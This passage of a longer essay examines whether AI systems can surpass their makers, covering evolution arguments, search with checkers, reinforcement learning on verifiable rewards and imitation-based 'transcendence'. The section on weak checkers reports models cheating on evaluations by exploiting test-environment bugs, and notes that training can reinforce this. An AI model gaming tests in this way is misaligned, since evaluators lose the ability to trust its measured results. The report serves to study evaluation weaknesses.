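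This is good evidence that thresholds for building things can exist, but poor evidence about the ability to design, because the machine does not invent the description D. The new machine is more complicated than its builder but not than the builder and D together, which agrees with the description-length bound. For someone who wants to build a better programmer, writing the description is the hard part. Bacteria are also above the threshold for reproduction with inherited changes, so being above it gives no reason to think people can design anything better than themselves.

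### Evolution as a maker without foresight

Evolution can produce new descriptions by making random changes and keeping those that help organisms survive and reproduce. Chalmers used this process as a second argument for his equivalence premise, reasoning that designers with foresight should be faster than evolution. Turing had made a similar point about designing learning machines. An experimenter who tries one design after another takes the place of natural selection, but can also work out why a design fails and choose a change likely to fix it.

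If evolution counts as a maker, it is an awkward case for a threshold theory, because it produced a great deal without any intelligence. This suggests that a maker with enough time and material needs no minimum ability. The comparison with human designers therefore depends on how much time their foresight saves. Chalmers noted that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he reserved the word "creation" for something more direct.

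Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on computers. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time and a billion years of evolution simulated in one year. They estimated that this would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶. Reaching the middle of their range, about 10³⁷, would require computers 10²¹ times as powerful, which would take about 140 years at the rate of improvement they assumed. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

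They also raised the more basic objection that humans may owe their existence to extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets with life, any intelligent beings who asked about their origins would find that evolution had produced them, because nobody would exist on the other planets to ask. Because of this observation selection effect, humans' existence may not indicate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

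Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compared two approaches:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class, such as intelligent beings. Every evolved intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so this fact alone does not favour either hypothesis.
- The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If a fair coin toss decides whether to create ten people or a thousand, anyone who finds that they exist should think the thousand a hundred times as likely. By the same reasoning, intelligence is almost certainly not that hard to evolve.

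The evolutionary argument survives under the self-indication assumption, but almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people find objectionable. Those who reject the assumption need evidence that the selection effect does not distort, such as abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent on separate branches. The selection effect guarantees that people will find these abilities in their own ancestors, but not that they will find them in octopuses. Even so, the common ancestor may have had some rare and lucky feature that all these lines inherited, and no other line has reached human-level intelligence.

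The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Shulman and Bostrom used Hanson's example of people trying to pick several locks by trial and error within an hour. Among the few who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left at the end. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for roughly another billion. If a billion years is also the typical gap between hard evolutionary steps, there were only a few such steps. With seven, only 21 per cent of planets like Earth that produce intelligence would have produced it this early. At most one hard step is likely to have happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

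Chalmers was sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that octopuses are evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. But he thought the doubts about the evolutionary argument were serious, so he gave it less weight than the argument from brain emulation. Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that people can build systems that reach the human level, since evolution has not yet produced anything more intelligent than people.

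### Equals, betters and the bootstrap fallacy

That gap between the human level and anything higher is central to Hall's (2007) review in *Self-improving AI*. If people build a machine that equals them, it can build another equal because it has the same abilities, and the line could continue forever without any member building something better. In the notation of takeoff points, G′(x) = G(x) is therefore not enough. Someone can expect human-level AI and still consistently deny that people are at a takeoff point.

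Hall's main subject was a stronger ability, to improve oneself without limit, which he called universality. Many AI researchers thought no machine could do this, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". They had seen one learning program after another improve for a while and then stall at a disappointingly low level.

The examples they cited most often were AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, from 1976, explored mathematics with a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were for choosing topics and experiments, and others were for rating how interesting the results were. AM added its discoveries to its stock of concepts and built on them. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines very close, by amazingly simple methods, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians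 appeared".

Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM apparently stalled because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. It kept adding concepts but still used the rules Lenat had given it. Eurisko tried to fix this by making heuristics themselves a subject for the program to explore, but this proved much harder. AM represented its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language close enough to mathematics that a small change to a concept often produced another meaningful one. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, so small changes to them seldom produced anything useful.

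These failures show that a program can make discoveries without becoming much better at making them, but not that every program must stall. Fermi's pile would have failed to sustain a chain reaction at every size up to 56 layers, and those failures would not have shown that a pile with 57 would fail too. Hall likewise thought that the case for a fallacy rested mainly on brains and programs below the level in question. The record is also out of date. In 2007, Hall wrote that research on programs that write programs had largely disappeared, which is no longer true.

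Critics of universality also argued on theoretical grounds that a learner fast enough to be useful must be limited. Any learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to consider some kinds of answer before others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn. Hall replied that a community can try many biases even if each of its members is stuck with one.

He also used biology against the sceptics. Cells reproduce themselves, but somebody who knew only about factories, which cannot, might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible. Evolution faces the same problem as AM, since every new structure increases the number of possible next steps. Hall argued that if evolution searched as AM did, it should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some way to keep a search manageable as its products become more complex, and programmers might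 be able to copy it. This is a reason to look for the method, but it does not show that people can find it.

### Chimpanzees and people

Hall considered another argument against universality. Chimpanzees learn and use tools, but they "will never create even a chimp-level AI", however long they work on it. People might likewise be unable to build an AI at their own level. They also learn in set phases and then mature, and nobody has experienced runaway self-improvement.

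Chimpanzees are good evidence that a maker can be fairly intelligent and still unable to build its equal. But chimpanzees cannot build AI of any kind, while people have already built machines that beat humans at chess, so the comparison does not indicate where the limit lies for humans.

Hall used the same animals to argue the other side. Humans and chimpanzees are genetically very similar, and he put their common ancestor about five million years ago. He estimated that about 100,000 chimpanzees were left, which is about how many humans are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about ten per cent larger than modern humans do, but their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. Hall concluded that such a large difference in results needs a difference in kind to explain it, and that an unlimited ability to learn would fit. The limit of one hard step since the chimpanzee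 split gives some support to both Chalmers and Hall, because it suggests that whatever separates the two species was not a long series of improbable inventions. But engineers could still find a single step very hard to repeat.

The contrast between people and chimpanzees is probably the best evidence that minds, like uranium, have thresholds. It does not establish that the ability people gained was unlimited. People might simply have become good enough at language and imitation to pass on what they learned, so that knowledge accumulated over generations. That would explain farms and cities without implying that people can build minds better than their own.

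History is also evidence against treating the human brain itself as the threshold. Modern humans reached Europe about 46,000 years ago by Hall's dates, and for more than 99 per cent of the time since, nobody could build a computer. If people are now at a takeoff point for programming, accumulated knowledge and tools must have brought them there. Hall suspected that the average individual is just below the level needed for unlimited improvement, and he made his most confident argument for universality about the scientific community.

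Chain reactions and self-reproducing machines show that thresholds can exist, and chimpanzees show that some intelligent makers are below the threshold for building something better than themselves. People are clearly past the thresholds for reproducing and for accumulating knowledge, but none of the analogies shows that they are past this one. Evolution comes closest, but it is evidence only that people might build an equal.

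## Exceeding people by search with a reliable check

AI developers now build systems that exceed people at some tasks by a process of variation and selection, like evolution or the method that Ashby proposed for chess machines. They repeat four steps:

1. The system proposes many candidate answers to a problem.
2. A checker tells the good candidates from the bad ones.
3. The developers, or a program they have written, keep the good ones.
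4. They train the system on what they kept, which makes it more likely to propose similar answers next time.

A system's makers only need to be able to recognize a good answer, not produce one, and recognizing is often much easier. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

### How good the checker has to be

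Suppose a system solves a certain problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the system would therefore solve the problem about 99.3 per cent of the time, using up to 500 times as much computation.

Even a small error rate in the checker can make most accepted answers wrong. Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the system produces about 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones in 500 attempts, the checker passes the 5 right answers and about 25 wrong ones, so only about 17 per cent of accepted answers are right. More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If the developers then train the system on the accepted answers, about five in six of its training examples will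 be wrong.

Harder problems need a more reliable checker. In this example, the system succeeds once in 100 attempts, so for nine in ten accepted answers to be right, the checker can pass only about one in 900 wrong answers. If the system succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the checker can pass only about one in 90,000. Checking everything twice helps if the two checks err independently. Two independent checks that each pass 5 per cent of wrong answers together pass only 0.25 per cent, and at the one-in-100 success rate, about 80 per cent of accepted answers are then right. Running the same test suite twice doesn't help in this way, because it misses the same faults each time.

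Developers could skip the training step and rely on search alone, but search needs more attempts as the success rate falls. A success rate of 1 per cent means 100 attempts per success on average, while a rate of one in a million means a million. If training on solved problems also makes the system better at harder ones, its success rate on a harder problem may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, which puts that problem within range of the next round of search. Otherwise the loop stops making progress once it has solved everything within range of the original search.

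### Programs that play against themselves

Samuel's checkers program used an early form of this loop. He had two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted the weights of its features as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost about three games, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, in case it was stuck. The program eventually played better than Samuel, but it still depended on his list of features.

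In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned partly from records of human games and had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and began by playing at random. It combined a search with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. Given a position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. The search then tried out 1,600 continuations before each move, which usually led to a better choice than the network's own suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to predict both the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game, and the improved network then made the search better.

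After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 games in a row against leading professionals. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. After four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors, it overtook Stockfish, a chess program already much stronger than any person. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

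Games such as Go suit the method unusually well because they have a combination of features that few other tasks share. The rules determine the winner without error and with almost no effort. The system also always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and gets useful information from them at every skill level.

### Training on mathematics and code

Some work in mathematics and programming can be checked reliably. A language model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people, and the result is called a base model. Developers can then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If a program can calculate the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

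Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the basic version. The model receives a problem x and writes an output y, and a checker V gives the reward

r = V(x, y),

which is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model to raise its average reward over all the problems, by making correct outputs more likely and incorrect ones less likely. In mathematics, the checker compares the model's final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

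The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as an improvement on an earlier method that depended on human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

This checker is weaker than the rules of Go. Somebody has to supply the problems and their answers. It also checks only the final answer, so a model can get the reward with bad reasoning and a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read correct answers to some of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Luck therefore explained little of the model's success on these problems, and somewhat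 more on harder competition problems.

### Proofs that no person had found

Comparing answers with known ones works only if somebody has already solved the problem, but a proof checker can verify a proof of something that nobody has proved before. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical proofs in such detail that a program can check every step.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, recounts that mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and in 2025 proved the three-dimensional case of one of its consequences, the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI's models proved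 local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles Kakeya in every dimension. The key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation.

On this problem the models went beyond what the whole field had achieved in 35 years, which is a higher bar than exceeding a single expert. Nobody at OpenAI had to know how to prove the conjecture. But the case is an imperfect example of the loop, because Lean confirmed a proof that the model had already found. OpenAI had the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October and the Lean version the next day. We can't tell from the dates what sort of checking the company used to train the model or to guide its search.

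Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone has written in its language. If that statement differs from the one mathematicians care about, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) raises this point about another result from the same announcement, a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Theorists had relied on it to estimate how long hard problems take, as Pearl (2026) explains in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. People still have to read the formal statement, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

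The statement Lean checks can also be narrower than the claims made alongside it. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the Lean proof does not cover the broader claims in OpenAI's six papers, including that there are infinitely many of these spaces.

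Much of what AI systems write in mathematics has no such check yet. As of 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model and marks which groups of papers have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The third result in its October announcement, on the mathematical foundations of the theory of the strong nuclear force, went to physicists for review instead. A model can now write proofs faster than specialists can read them, so the lack of a formal check can become the main obstacle.

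### New abilities or better access to old ones

Yue and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a language model new abilities. They suspected that it only makes the model quicker to find answers it could already reach.

To test this, they used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that has gained a new ability should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

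Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with versions that other researchers had trained from them. They made similar comparisons on programming problems and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. They also found that the base models were already likely to produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used.

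An invented example with two problems shows how the results can cross over.

| | Success on A per attempt | Success on B per attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model far better on problem A but removes its small chance of solving problem B. Someone who gives each model one attempt will prefer the trained model, but will prefer the base model if they have a checker and can run 256 attempts.

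Several later papers explain why training might have this effect. *AGPO* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities must add up to one, so making some correct solutions more likely makes everything else less likely, including correct solutions the model has not tried yet. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training mainly reweights what the model already produces unless something outside the model makes it explore. Training also cannot reward a success that never occurs. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, there is a 99.2 per cent chance that eight attempts will all fail and the model will learn nothing about how to succeed.

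Other researchers have obtained gains by changing how they train:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the average. When the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight, the share it could solve within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could make it fall.
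- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) chose training problems to suit the limits of what the model could solve. This raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training matters. If a model had first studied written solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning improved its single attempts but slightly reduced what it could solve in 32. If it went straight to reinforcement learning, both improved. The researchers suspect that a model which has seen the solutions refines them instead of looking for others.

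Ordinary training did about as badly in the second of these studies as Yue and colleagues had reported, which supports their measurement. Their explanation looks less secure, because the loss seems to come from the usual choice of problems and training stages, which developers can change. The length of training may matter too. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which prolonged training let models solve tasks that the base model failed even with very many attempts. But it also cites work in which researchers came close to the trained models' results, or beat them, by sampling more cleverly from the base model without further training.

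*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined where the improvement comes from. On 120 problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students, training raised a small model's success on single attempts from 10 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token (a word or piece of a word) differed. This happened at only about 4 per cent of positions, yet it recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model favour its most likely outputs did not reliably recover the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from a small number of changed decisions. This doesn't settle whether the ability was new, because changing a few decisions may be enough to solve problems that the model used to fail.

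Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. AlphaGo Zero began by choosing moves at random. If a game requires 100 particular moves, with 200 legal choices each time, a random player will find them about once in 10²³⁰ games. In that sense, training only made AlphaGo Zero more likely to play moves it could already play, but nobody would say that it could play Go at the start. In practice, the number of attempts needed matters, because a search can make 256 attempts but not 10²³⁰.

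This dispute matters less for whether systems can exceed people than for what happens over many rounds of training. If a base model, given many attempts and a reliable checker, can solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve, then the model and the checker together already exceed people at that problem. If training only improves access to what the base model can already reach, gains from repeated rounds will level off near that limit, and developers will need a better base model to go further. If training can extend the limit, each round may allow the next to solve new problems. The evidence from 2026 suggests that training can extend the limit somewhat, but most of it comes from specially designed training on small models.

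### When the checker is missing, slow or open to gaming

*SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in areas where the right answer is ambiguous. Nobody can write a program that reliably decides whether an essay is insightful or a research question is worth asking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success may be ill-defined or slow to confirm.

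A slow check limits search even if it is perfectly accurate. If testing an idea takes three months, testing 500 ideas one after another takes 125 years. A laboratory could test them all at once, but it would need 500 sets of equipment and people to run them. A search that takes little time or equipment in Go or programming may therefore be impossible in medicine.

A system can also exploit a weak checker. METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) detected so much cheating that the measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Training can reinforce such cheating, because it strengthens whatever passes the checker. The arithmetic above used a fixed rate of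 5 per cent for wrong answers that pass the checker, but that rate may rise with every round of training as the system gets better at producing them.

Where no program can judge the answers, developers can ask people, which is slow, or another AI model, which may be unreliable. METR's researchers tested the second option in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Antipov (2026) described the results in a Russian news report, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов*. A model's scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' own when it graded work by a weaker model, but were too high when it graded work by a model at least as strong as itself. On some tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored the work of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

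This is a serious weakness for the loop, because the grading becomes unreliable just when the system being trained catches up with its grader. If the pass mark is 0.7, work that deserves 0.55 will pass with a score of 0.75. The comparison assumes that the human scores are right, but people may also misjudge work that is better than their own. In that case nobody has a reliable check, a problem that doesn't arise in chess or formal proofs.

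### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

If checking limits progress, models should improve most where checking is easy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are hard to check. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use the easily checked kind, on which models have improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research instead, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

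Kinniment and colleagues found a similar difference. In programming and optimization, they often could not find experts who did better than the best models, but the models' advantage shrank when a task required choosing a research direction or judging someone else's work. They also asked models to design new tests of AI ability and judged none of the results useful. The models kept proposing familiar tests with automatically checkable answers, even when asked for something else. When models graded critiques of philosophical arguments, the best of them did better than the researchers' estimate for experts with five minutes to think, but none matched experts with 15 minutes.

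Tests of individual models and of ordinary work also suggest that models do better where answers are easy to check. In METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), the model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested before could not solve, but it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI has also found a speed-up in AI progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It noted that answers in these subjects are easy to check, but also that developers have deliberately targeted them, so ease of checking may not be the whole explanation.

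Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He looked for kinds of task where AI is not improving rapidly and struggled to find any. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He argues that tasks vary by degree in how easily they can be checked, that the usual training still works when checks are slower, and that some of what models learn on checkable tasks carries over to others. Some of METR's results support him. Opus 5.5 came close to designing acceptable tests, whereas a year earlier every model METR tried had clearly failed.

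Todd's constant lag is compatible with a growing gap. Suppose a model scores 4 on checkable tasks and 1 on open-ended ones, and both scores double every year. The open-ended score is two years behind. Two years later the scores are 16 and 4, so the lag is still two years but the difference has grown from 3 to 12. The two sides would disagree about the future only if the lag itself lengthened, and a few years of results on open-ended tasks are not enough to establish that.

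Todd also suggests that discovering more efficient learning algorithms is probably a checkable task, since researchers can train a model with a new algorithm and measure how well it does. But each check requires a training run, and a promising result on a small model may not hold for a large one. This search can therefore make far fewer attempts than one that only runs a set of programming tests.

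## Exceeding people by learning from them

A base model learns by predicting text that people wrote, without any checker. It can still exceed those people, because it learns from many of them, who know different things and make different mistakes, and because developers can choose how to use what it has learned. A model that copied one person exactly, mistakes included, could at best equal that person, so a perfect imitation of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess.

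### Transcendence and the limit on copying

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the name transcendence to the case in which a model trained only to imitate a set of experts scores higher than the best of them. An "expert" here is anyone whose behaviour is in the training data, however unskilled. The definition uses a reward r(x, y), which measures how good the output y is for the input x. In chess, x could be a position, y a move, and r the chance of winning after that move. An expert f gives each possible output a probability f(y|x), and R(f) is the expert's average reward over all the inputs in some test. If f₁ to fₖ are the experts and f̂ is the model, transcendence means that

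R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where the right-hand side is the average reward of the best single expert.

Suppose that one expert, picked at random, responds to each input in the training data. Given unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, a model trained to predict these responses will learn the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̂(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k.

The model's average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's reward. This proves the objection under these assumptions, because an exact copy of the mixture can never achieve transcendence. The copy does worse than the best expert unless all the experts are equally good.

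### Why the likeliest answer can be better

A model can choose its outputs in different proportions from those it learned. Developers can set a temperature, τ, that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them all to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely output.

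Suppose that two players face a position with one good move and two tempting blunders:

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second player | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model finds the good move as often as either player does. At a low temperature, the model almost always finds it, because it is the only move that both players sometimes play. Neither player could get this benefit alone, because each one's favourite move is a blunder.

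Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts. If each expert always gives the same response to a given input, the most likely output is the one most experts choose. They proved that if always picking the most likely output beats the best expert, then sampling at any temperature below some threshold does too.

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the people who cast it. Suppose that 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average about 61 of them are right, and the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With only 11 judges, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If all 101 judges make the same mistakes, however, the vote is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

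Real groups are usually somewhere in between. Suppose the judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 30 per cent of questions. On the rest, each is right six times out of seven, and their errors are independent. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. With enough judges, the majority will be right on almost all of the other questions, but it will always be wrong on the 30 per cent affected by the misconception, so its accuracy can't exceed 70 per cent.

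A model can learn to outperform a single expert from that expert's examples alone if the expert's errors are random. For example, a player might know the best of 30 legal moves in every position but pick a move at random 40 per cent of the time. The best move then has a probability of about 61 per cent and each of the others about 1.3 per cent, so a model that learns these probabilities and always picks the most likely move will play perfectly. Few people err this way, because most of us repeat our mistakes.

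### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

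Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, using a newer version than the one AlphaZero had beaten. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score well over 90 per cent against them, so the model capped at 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. It surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts.

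Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A vote among weak players would have this effect if they mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in different positions.

The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. The better players' remaining mistakes would then be shared, and a vote cannot remove shared mistakes. As evidence, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher caps.

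This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence comes from three models, and the common positions are mostly from openings and endgames. None of the models ended up much above 1500, which might simply be about as well as a model this small can play from written records. A simulation with five artificial experts supports the general idea more directly, because the model surpassed the experts when they differed enough from one another and the temperature was low.

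Zhang and colleagues wrote that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Drawing on specialists

The theorem about copying assumes that every expert is equally likely to respond to any input, but in practice lawyers write more about law than about cryptography. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this and distinguishes three routes to transcendence: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising is the majority vote described above.

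The researchers tested all three in an invented world. They took a network of facts from a real database and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could already know the facts. Each simulated expert had its own version of the network, usually with some facts wrong, and wrote paragraphs of simple sentences from it. They then trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete facts.

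In the denoising experiment, the experts' errors were independent. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong names, so the right answer is usually the most common one even without a majority. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

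Selection works even without a low temperature. Suppose that a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 per cent. If each of them wrote nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a faithful copy of the mixture will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent of the time. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a faithful copy can beat both only if

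E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0.

Here r(a) is expert a's average reward on a question, g(a) is the probability that a writes about it, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, experts who know more about a question must also tend to write more about it. In the experiment, the model got nearly everything right even when individual experts knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

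Generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know who rules a country and another where that person was born, but neither could name the birthplace of the country's ruler. The researchers trained a larger model on the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that one expert knew. On two-step questions that needed two experts' facts, it scored 34 per cent, against 20 per cent for a simple statistical shortcut. The model had learned nearly all of the single facts, so its errors came mostly from failing to combine them. More varied wording in the training text raised the score to 37 per cent.

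Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its score to over 60 per cent. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this turns the problem back into selection, because the model then answers two questions in a row, each of which some expert could have answered. Of the three routes, only generalization gives answers that nobody in the group had, and even those follow from facts the group already knew. The framework does not cover what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery".

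### Strong students with weak teachers

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied a case in which the student has more underlying ability than its teacher. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on these labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, and called that result the ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

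PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one image-recognition test, the teacher scored 56.6 per cent. A student trained on the teacher's labels scored 64.2 per cent, and the same student trained on correct labels scored 74.9 per cent. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore beat the teacher by 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42 per cent.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student recovered about 25 per cent, or nearly 80 per cent when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered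 about 10 per cent.

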